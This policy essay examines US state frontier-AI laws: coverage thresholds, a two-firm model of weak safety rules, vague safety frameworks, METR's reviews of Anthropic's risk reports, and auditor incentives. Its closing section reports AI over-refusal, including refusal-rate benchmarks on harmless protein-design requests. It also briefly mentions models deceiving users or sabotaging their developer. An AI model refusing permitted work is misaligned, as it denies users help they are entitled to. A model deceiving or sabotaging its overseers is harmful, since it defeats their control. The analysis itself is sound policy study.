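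The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score has also been falling, by about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that takes $1,000 of computation today would cost about $6 in two years. The estimate doesn't show how quickly training compute is falling. But if the training compute needed for a given level of ability fell only threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, close to the EU's lower threshold.

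### What counts as training?

Compute is also harder to count than it seems. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts. They face the same question when a developer tries an experimental method that adds nothing to the model's abilities, or when a model keeps learning after its release. California's law does count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced o1. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but they worry that states will answer them differently, so that a model is covered in one state and exempt in the next.

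The threshold mainly gives developers who are already close to it an incentive to stay below it. Such a developer has a reason to prefer whichever count of operations puts it below, and could also cut a planned run from 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations to 0.99 × 10²⁶ with hardly any effect on the model. But a company competing to build the best model may want to use several times the threshold, and would lose far more by staying below it than it would spend on publishing a safety framework.

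Limits on access to compute can change how companies develop AI. *Mapping AI Policy*, a 2026 primer from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that American export controls may have led the Chinese company DeepSeek to develop more efficient methods. A disclosure duty burdens a company much less than losing access to chips, so it should create a much weaker incentive to develop such methods.

### Why moving the number doesn't solve the problem

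The threshold will also cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Both forecasts are hard to check because developers often keep their training compute secret.

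The American limit on supercomputer exports had a similar problem, and the government kept raising the limit. That works when a rule only covers too much, but a compute threshold can cover too much and too little at once. Suppose that in 2030 a model can help with a biological weapon after only 10²⁵ operations of training, while 200 models exceed 10²⁶. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ would spare many harmless models but also exempt more of the dangerous ones. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would cover the dangerous models, along with hundreds of others that regulators have no time to examine.

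California's threshold determines which companies are frontier developers, and then which of their models need a published risk summary. This adds to the gap, because a covered company can release a capable distilled model below the threshold without a summary.

According to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, the European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, while California's law only requires officials to reassess the definition each year. The think tank wants Congress to require a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing California's law, says the choice of which companies to cover is among those that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

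A definition based on capabilities directly targets what lawmakers worry about. But if a model is covered only once someone finds that it can do something dangerous, its developer has a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan call these incentives perverse. The public still relies mostly on developers to find such dangers, so if developers tested less, a law meant to reveal risks would backfire by leaving everyone knowing less about them. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by having outsiders run the tests, but outside testers would need access to the model, and dangerous abilities may appear during training, before anyone can measure them well.

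### What does a revenue threshold prevent?

Suppose a safety framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost a developer $5 million a year, regardless of its size. That is 25% of revenue for a company with $20 million in revenue, 1% for one with $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. A law without an exemption for small companies could easily drive the smallest one out of the market while barely affecting the largest.

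The $500 million threshold in the state AI laws exempts small companies from the most expensive duties, which removes most of the problem that fixed costs caused under the GDPR. The GDPR also led websites to drop small suppliers, because a site could share responsibility for a supplier's violations. The state AI laws put their duties only on developers, so a hospital that buys a model from a small developer takes on no extra legal risk under them and has no similar reason to switch to a large one.

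A company with close to $500 million in revenue still has a small incentive to stay below the threshold. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $25 million in revenue to cover $5 million in compliance costs, so it would be better off stopping just below $500 million than ending up between $500 million and $525 million. But a company growing by 50% a year would pass through that range in about six weeks, and few AI companies would give up years of growth to avoid it.

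The incentive depends on how much the duty costs. If crossing the threshold cost $100 million a year, the same company would need $1 billion in revenue before growth paid off. Lawmakers who add expensive duties could phase them in above the threshold.

A bigger weakness is that revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company could raise $3 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and use it only internally. With no sales, it would avoid the framework and audit duties. A developer that gives its model away could avoid them too. The revenue threshold protects competition well, but it leaves out some developers that a safety law should cover.

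### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage mainly on the company. In their example, the rules would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they say lawmakers could count only spending on compute or combine several measures.

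They mainly argue that many risks come from how a company behaves. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful model. A rule about the developer's models would not cover this, because the theft doesn't change any of them. Dangers can also come from combining models. One model might be a very capable agent that lacks information about making pathogens, while a weaker model from the same company has it. A regulator who examined them separately could approve both and miss what they can do together.

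Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes riskier because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. The bank comparison fits a developer that runs its model on its own computers and keeps updating it. An open-weight model is more like the drug, because people can keep using their downloaded copies whatever the developer does.

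Regulating the company also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly update their models, combine them and connect them to other software. A law could require a covered company to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it has found, and also whenever it makes a decision that could greatly increase risk. These duties would apply whether the company called the result a new model or an update.

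Thresholds based on compute, revenue and spending can give very different answers. The developers in this table are invented:

| Developer | Largest training run (operations) | Yearly revenue | AI research spending | Above 10²⁶? | Full duties under state laws? | Above $1 billion in spending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 5 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $15 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
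| Rich start-up with no product | 2 × 10²⁶ | $0 | $2 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Technology giant with efficient models | 8 × 10²⁵ | $50 billion | $3 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Medium-sized firm in 2030 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | $150 million | Yes | No | No |
| Small firm that distils a capable model | 10²⁴ | $30 million | $40 million | No | No | No |

The spending test works well for the first four rows. It covers the start-up and the giant, and leaves out a firm that may be far behind the frontier by 2030. None of the tests covers the small firm in the last row, which could be a serious omission if that firm's model is dangerous.

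One of two objections that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider is that a company might split its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. They reply, convincingly, that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

The other objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They admit they "do not have any very good answer" to this. They would still regulate the largest developers, whose models may pose new kinds of risk, and would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from other developers' models. LawAI raises a related concern that, where new firms can enter easily, rules that bind only established companies may shift the activity to less scrupulous providers. Training a frontier model is still far too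 expensive for most newcomers, but matching last year's frontier is not. As costs fall, a fixed $1 billion threshold would miss more of the models that match it.

Supporters of compute thresholds can also reply that computing operations are easier to define than research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's draft covers work meant to give a model reasoning comparable to typical human thought. A company's accountants would have to decide which salaries, chips and failed projects count as such work. Their decisions could matter for a company that spends $1.1 billion, though not for one that spends $15 billion.

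The state laws already combine the two approaches. They cover a company based on a training run, then regulate some of its conduct, such as how it protects its models and uses them internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan say this mix could be a sensible intermediate step.

### Who in the supply chain should be responsible?

A hospital may summarise doctors' notes with software that a medical company built on a general model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Lawmakers could require either the medical company or the model's developer to make the product safe. The medical company seems the natural choice because it knows how doctors will use the software. LawAI notes that rules for downstream firms like this one can restrict one use of a model without restricting others.

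But a rule for the medical company alone could make the software less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how, using a mathematical model of two firms. A developer makes the general technology, and a specialist adapts it. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The developer then chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist decides how much to add. They sell the product and share the revenue. If either firm drops out, neither earns anything.

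In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms choose. Buyers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals its total safety. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, which makes every further improvement more expensive than the last. If the developer adds *g*, the specialist adds *s* and they split revenue evenly, they earn

developer: ½(*g* + *s*) − *g*²

specialist: ½(*g* + *s*) − *s*²

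Without regulation, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each firm stops at 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.5 and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to 0.49, just below its current level of 0.5. The developer can then contribute nothing to safety, because the specialist must provide the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist stays but earns only about 0.005. The developer earns 0.245, more than before, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

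Without the rule, the specialist would have added 0.25 whatever the developer did, so cutting the developer's effort would have made the product less safe and reduced its revenue. The rule guarantees that the specialist will make up any shortfall from the minimum. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and a minimum of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing as before.

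A stronger rule has the opposite effect. These results all use the formulas above:

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

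In the last row, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. The firms can't reach this result by a promise alone. If the developer voluntarily added 0.5, the specialist would do best by adding only 0.25, which would earn it 0.3125 and leave the developer with 0.125. The developer would expect this and refuse to go first. If a rule binds both firms, each can rely on the other to do its part.

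In the table's example, the rule backfires because it is weak, not because it leaves out the developer. A strict rule for the specialist alone also doubles safety. Leaving out the developer determines who pays. If a strict rule covers only the specialist, the specialist earns nothing, so any further cost would drive it out of the market and the product would disappear.

### Which assumptions produce the backfire?

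The full model lets the firms invest in performance as well as safety. In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire in this model whenever costs rise with the square of effort and both firms would have invested in safety and performance without a rule. Letting the firms bargain over their shares of revenue doesn't prevent this. A rule can backfire when it covers both firms and sets the developer's minimum too low, but not when it covers only the developer.

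These results depend heavily on the specialist being able to replace the safety that the developer leaves out. That is plausible for the doctors' notes, where the medical company can add human review and check for errors. It is much less plausible if the model has learned to deceive its users, because a medical company could hardly detect the deception, let alone correct it. If the specialist couldn't meet the standard without the developer's help, the developer would have to keep contributing or lose the sale.

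A rule can backfire this way only if the market also rewards safety before there is any law, because a minimum cannot reduce investment that firms would not have made anyway. Hospitals will pay for accurate notes, so a weak rule could well replace effort firms were already making. Hospitals will probably pay much less for protection against a biological attack on strangers. The backfire is therefore a greater risk for rules on ordinary product safety than for rules on catastrophes.

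Laufer and colleagues also assume that the specialist obeys the rule and that its work never makes the technology less safe, though they acknowledge that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards. They leave competition for later research. A real developer sells to many specialists, and some of them could switch to a rival with a safer model, so cutting back on safety would cost the developer more than it does in the example.

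In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer says the model doesn't measure any existing law. He compares the problem to a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but leaves large suppliers alone, so the suppliers relax their own checks. The model is good evidence that this response is possible and makes sense for the developer, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

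The current state laws on frontier AI avoid this backfire because they regulate the developer. Congress could create the conditions for it by overriding those laws without replacing the duties they impose on developers, while leaving weak rules on AI users in place. The June 2026 federal discussion draft would avoid this by giving large developers federal duties.

Even a strict rule for downstream firms can have serious side effects. In 2025, Texas legislators considered HB 1709, which would have required written risk plans from companies using AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other important services. The bill defined a decision very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan read it to mean that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. Some companies would probably have stopped using AI for such tasks.

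### Are a few large developers easier to supervise?

A law that covers only a few companies is easier to enforce. A regulator with 50 inspectors could assign ten to each of five developers, but if the law covered 200, each inspector would have to cover four. LawAI adds that large companies are better able to comply and have reputations to lose. Competition can also lead developers to spend less on safety measures that customers don't notice.

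Having few developers creates other dangers. LawAI cites the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators. The inspectors in the example might learn most of what they know from the five companies they inspect, and hope to work for one of them later. If hundreds of millions of people rely on the same model, one flaw can affect them all at once. With more developers, another company may notice the problem or offer a replacement.

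The coverage thresholds in the state laws probably have little effect on this balance. There are few frontier developers because training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. An extra $5 million a year hardly changes that, and the revenue threshold exempts most newcomers from it. Lawmakers therefore shouldn't count easier supervision as a reason to burden small firms. Doing so would slightly reduce competition and still leave the same few large developers to supervise.

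### Which line suits which duty

Compute is a reasonable basis for imposing light duties, such as notifying a regulator or reporting an incident, because they add little burden when a model turns out to be harmless. But falling below a compute threshold is weak evidence that a model is safe enough to ignore, so regulators should be able to add a smaller model after outside tests show that it is dangerous. They should also be able to drop larger models that are no longer near the frontier. A compute threshold is unlikely to backfire at the current cost of compliance, but the number of dangerous models it misses will grow each year.

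A revenue threshold is better suited to expensive duties such as yearly audits, where protecting small firms matters most. Lawmakers could improve the state laws by also covering any frontier developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would cover rich start-ups that have no product while still exempting firms that could not afford an audit.

Rules that cover firms based on their place in the supply chain are the most clearly at risk of backfiring, but only when they impose a weak safety duty that falls mainly on downstream firms. Lawmakers who want to regulate a downstream firm, such as a medical company, should first find out how safe its products already are, then require a higher level of safety and give the developer a meaningful share of the work.

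## Can safety frameworks and audits become paperwork?

Website operators design their own tracking consent banners, and most design them to get visitors to accept. Frontier developers have similar freedom, because each writes the safety framework that the state then holds it to. The laws list the topics a framework must cover, but the developer decides how strict to be on each.

The comparison isn't exact, because a website earns more from every visitor who agrees, while a developer has its own reasons to prevent a disaster. But strict promises can delay a release, so a developer still gains by making flexible ones.

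### Why precise promises are risky to make

Suppose one developer's framework contains 40 precise promises, such as giving outside biologists four weeks with every new model. Another's contains five vague ones, such as arranging "appropriate" testing. If each developer has a 2% chance of breaking any given promise in a year, the chances of at least one violation are

precise framework: 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

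vague framework: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

The first developer is probably safer, but it is more than five times as likely to break the law. The gap may be even wider, because it is hard to prove that testing was not appropriate.

A $1 million fine won't worry a company with billions in revenue, but its lawyers may worry about the publicity, or about how a broken promise would look in a later lawsuit, so they will want fewer promises and softer wording. But business customers may refuse to rely on an empty framework, and Illinois bases its penalties on severity, so a small lapse there should bring only a small fine.

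The major developers published frameworks before any law required them. If laws requiring publication make the frameworks less precise than they would otherwise have been, the public will know less about how companies handle severe risks, and the requirement will have backfired.

### Did frameworks get vaguer in 2026?

Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect. The new version dropped a commitment to pause training if adequate safeguards weren't ready. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new version's basic design principle and says the change broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, defends the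 rewrite and argues that companies should treat such policies as works in progress.

The timing fits the theory that legal duties discourage firm promises, but SB 53 probably wasn't the main cause. OpenAI had loosened its framework in April 2025, before California passed the law, by allowing itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Competition was already pushing companies toward flexibility. A better test would be to count how many promises in each large developer's framework were specific enough for someone to prove a violation, before and after January 2026.

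Anthropic weakened its commitments about future conduct but now discloses more about its practices, including through regular risk reports. In its 186-page report from August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also revealed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports and notes that Anthropic disclosed much of their content voluntarily.

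This combination makes sense for a company under a framework law, because breaking a promise about next year can be a violation, while giving an honest account of last year can't, though it may be embarrassing.

A developer can also change the standard it measures itself against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. The company chose both the old and the new thresholds, though the new ones may well be clearer or stricter.

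### An alleged breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, Fortune reported. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving the company or sabotaging its work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

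OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that this model could not. The company said it was confident it had complied. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but the dispute shows how a vague sentence protects the company that wrote it. If the state had written the rule, a court would ask what the legislature intended. Because OpenAI wrote it, the regulator has to work out what OpenAI intended, and the best source of evidence for that is OpenAI itself.

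### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether developers' reports are reliable comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. An official who checked only whether Anthropic had published a risk assessment would have missed these problems.

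The August report had a subtler problem. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

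The public sentence was true by Anthropic's own best estimate, but it understated the acceleration because a reader could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97. The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

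METR published a second, larger study on the same day, 5 November. Anthropic had given METR about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially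 sensitive. METR acknowledged in the assessment that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason is serious, because if the missing pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could increase the danger that METR was measuring. But Anthropic could give the same reason for leaving out details that are merely embarrassing, and the public can't tell whether it has. An official with a duty of confidentiality could read the pages and find out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

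METR's work may still have had an effect. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, concluded from the study that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. Anthropic might have disclosed this without METR, but it would have been very hard to stay silent for long after METR's reports.

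### How independent was METR?

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept model access and free usage from the companies, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It also depends on companies for access, and the terms have varied. In September, Anthropic could edit METR's summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final text, as METR (2026) discloses. In October, Anthropic could redact or veto METR's review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it did neither. They had seen only the company's internal report. In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers when a redaction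 mattered to its conclusions.

A reviewer that needs a company to invite it back has a reason to be gentle. METR doesn't seem to have been, since it called one report's evidence inadequate and another's wording uninformative. These findings also make Anthropic look worse than developers that never allowed such close review. If critics punish only the company that allows it, other companies will learn to refuse.

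### "Trust but verify"

Supporters of framework laws accept that companies will write cautious documents, but say these are still useful. *Trust but Verify*, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, Marta Ziosi and 11 others published in November 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that an early rule may be wrong, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies reveal how they manage risk, so that lawmakers can write better rules later. Companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims.

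The events at Anthropic partly support this argument. METR could say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold only because the company had published one. Nobody outside the company would have known about the missing filters without the August report. Both disclosures are useful to anyone drafting a stricter law. But Anthropic disclosed more than SB 53 required, so SB 53 deserves only some of the credit.

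Evidence helps only if someone acts on it. Researchers had shown by 2020 that most cookie banners on popular British sites were unlawful, and in late 2026 the EU was still negotiating a replacement. Developers also choose much of what they reveal. If five developers each describe only the tests that went well, lawmakers will get a misleading picture despite having plenty of documents.

Verification is also weak in California. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly outside audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but legislators removed the requirement before the law passed. Illinois later included it in its own legislation.

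### An Illinois audit, step by step

In Illinois, each large developer will choose and pay an auditor every year from 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with experts in frontier AI safety, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the following year.

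The developer has to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect its secrets, it can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copies or notes. These limits are reasonable for files a foreign government might want to steal, but a developer could also use them to make a thorough audit very slow.

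The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which mostly means publishing the required documents and following its own framework. The law sets no outside standard for how safe a model must be. If the framework promises "appropriate" testing, the developer will probably pass if it has records of some testing it considered appropriate. An auditor could still catch a developer that ignored a clear promise, so the audit makes a precise framework more valuable to the public but also riskier for the developer to write.

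The auditor's report must describe any important departures from the rules, the reasons for them, the company's internal controls and the methods used. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years.

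The last step could defeat much of the purpose, because if an Illinois auditor wrote a report like METR's, enforcement officials might receive it without the most informative evidence. They could presumably demand the rest in an investigation, but they would first need a reason to suspect something. Sending them the full report in confidence would be a simple improvement.

### What changed auditors' behaviour in Gujarat

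The Indian state of Gujarat had a similar system for factories. Plants that might pollute heavily had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

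Researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups for two years. One group kept the old audit system. In the other, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

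Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters accounted for most of the fall.

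Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and the same auditor reported more honestly under the new system's incentives. These auditors knew how to measure pollution, so incompetence can't explain the false readings.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
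| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed fee | The developer, whatever the result |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | Rarely | Yes, for a random sample | The law doesn't require it |
| What does the auditor check? | Emissions against a legal limit | Emissions against a legal limit | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework |

On the first three questions, Illinois is much closer to the system that failed. Its ban on paying for a particular result doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor can still be lenient to get hired again. Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment and repeat measurements and changed the pay all at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. A state that copied only one of these changes might see much less improvement.

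The last question limits how far the experiment applies to AI. A second engineer can repeat a measurement at the same chimney, but two good evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Repeat checks would work best for facts, such as whether a promised test took place and whether the published score matches the record. For harder judgments, a state could give auditors a test model with a known hidden flaw and see who finds it.

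Honest auditors also need a meaningful standard to check against. Gujarat's auditors compared plants with a limit set by the state. If each factory had set its own limit, the auditors would have accurately reported compliance with lenient limits, and the air might not have improved at all.

### Would licensed bodies compete to be lenient?

The federal discussion draft from June 2026 would address part of this problem. Large developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization twice a year. The verifier would check compliance and judge whether the developer's framework was adequate, so a vague framework could fail. The licensing office could suspend or revoke a verifier's licence.

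California's SB 813 has a similar aim but is voluntary for developers. In the July 2026 version, a state commission would write a minimum standard based on existing law and an advanced standard based on best current practice. It would also write procedures for deciding whether to suspend or remove an auditor, taking into account conflicts of interest, poor records and misleading reports.

A licence gives a verifier something to lose, but whether that is enough depends on how many clients it has. Suppose a verifier makes $1 million a year from each of five developers and finds a serious problem at one of them. If it reports the problem, that developer switches to a competitor, which costs the verifier $1 million a year. If it keeps quiet and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all $5 million. Keeping quiet pays whenever the chance of being caught is below

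1 ÷ 5 = 20%

A verifier with only two clients profits from hiding a problem at one of them whenever the chance of losing its licence for doing so is below 50%. This is worrying for frontier AI, because so few companies would need a verifier that each could provide a large part of a verifier's income. If the government assigned verifiers instead, a verifier would not lose its client by reporting a problem, so even a small chance of losing its licence would be a reason to be honest.

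Competition can discourage lenient verification where failures are common enough to reveal which verifiers are lenient, because customers, insurers and courts would then ignore their certificates. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could have a perfect record for ten years. The danger of lenient verification is greatest under a voluntary scheme like California's, where a developer that expects a bad assessment can choose a different verifier or none.

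Assigned verifiers could also become too strict. If they lose their licence for missing a danger but face no penalty for a false alarm, they will raise alarms about harmless models. The repeat checks should therefore count both missed dangers and false alarms.

Several people who would be subject to these rules accept much of this. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models. In an accompanying proposal, the company suggested licensing evaluators and paying them from government or pooled funds, so that none depended on a single developer. Under the proposal, evaluators could publish their criticisms, including criticisms of redactions, as long as they protected confidential information. Governor Newsom's advisers have also suggested that California might assign auditors.

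The hardest part of auditing frontier AI may be finding auditors. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the existing auditing industry "virtually non-existent" when they opposed the state's bill on AI auditors. These groups have an interest in delay, but Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on complying, also expects a shortage. Financial auditors may not understand frontier models, and AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits. Many people who understand the models have worked for a developer or soon will. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California emergency office that receives developers' reports under SB 53.

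A strict ban on past ties would exclude many of the best candidates. The 1838 steamboat law had a similar effect when it barred anyone with an interest in making steam engines, boilers or other steamboat machinery from serving as an inspector. Lawmakers could allow former employees to work as auditors but make them sell their shares and wait a few years before returning to a company they have audited. They could also start with a small public fund and a few assigned audits in 2027 to find out how good the auditors are before the Illinois requirement begins.

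## Could liability make developers refuse more and report less?

A developer can be sued when one of its models causes harm. It can lower that risk by making its models safer, but also by training them to refuse harmless requests more often or by keeping fewer records of its own accidents.

### Why developers might refuse too much

Someone hurt after following a chatbot's advice may sue the company that made it, but a person who asks a harmless question and gets no answer has no obvious reason to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of hiding ChatGPT's dangers (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

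This is the same one-sided penalty that could lead a social network to delete any post with more than a 2% chance of being illegal. That figure assumed that a wrong deletion cost the network 1 and a wrongly kept post cost it 50. A needless refusal probably costs an AI developer more than 1, because the user notices it at once, may be paying for the service and can ask a competitor's model the same question. People whose posts get deleted often stay, because their readers are still on that network. If a needless refusal costs the developer 10, it will refuse only when the chance of harm is above

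10 ÷ (10 + 50) ≈ 17%

But if a harmful answer could help someone build a biological weapon and would cost 100,000, the cutoff falls to about 0.01%. Competition should therefore limit refusals on everyday subjects but have little effect on the most dangerous ones.

OpenAI faced both pressures in 2025. After a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the company seemed to be working urgently on changes, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to protect users' mental health, which made it less useful to many others. He promised to relax most of the restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). Competitors such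 as xAI had already released more sexually explicit chatbots (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, 2025). Altman said OpenAI now had better tools to handle the risks, so competition may not have been the only reason for the change.

### How much do models refuse?

Some developers advertise how rarely their models refuse. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) compares Hermes 4, an open-weight model, with its rivals on 166 requests of kinds that leading models usually refuse. Higher scores mostly mean fewer refusals. Hermes 4 scored 57, xAI's Grok 4 scored 51 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 11. Some of the requests were harmful, so GPT-5's low score doesn't prove that it refused too much.

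Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, separated harmless from risky requests more carefully. They wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, changing only the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or a toxin or other tightly controlled agent. In May 2026 they gave all 141 requests to 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from less than 1% to about 95% across the models.

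Fear of American lawsuits can't explain that range. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused the most, while Amazon's Nova Pro was among the models that refused least, although Amazon could lose a lot of money in an American court. The developer's region did not predict how often a model refused harmless requests. The individual company mattered much more, and the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other models.

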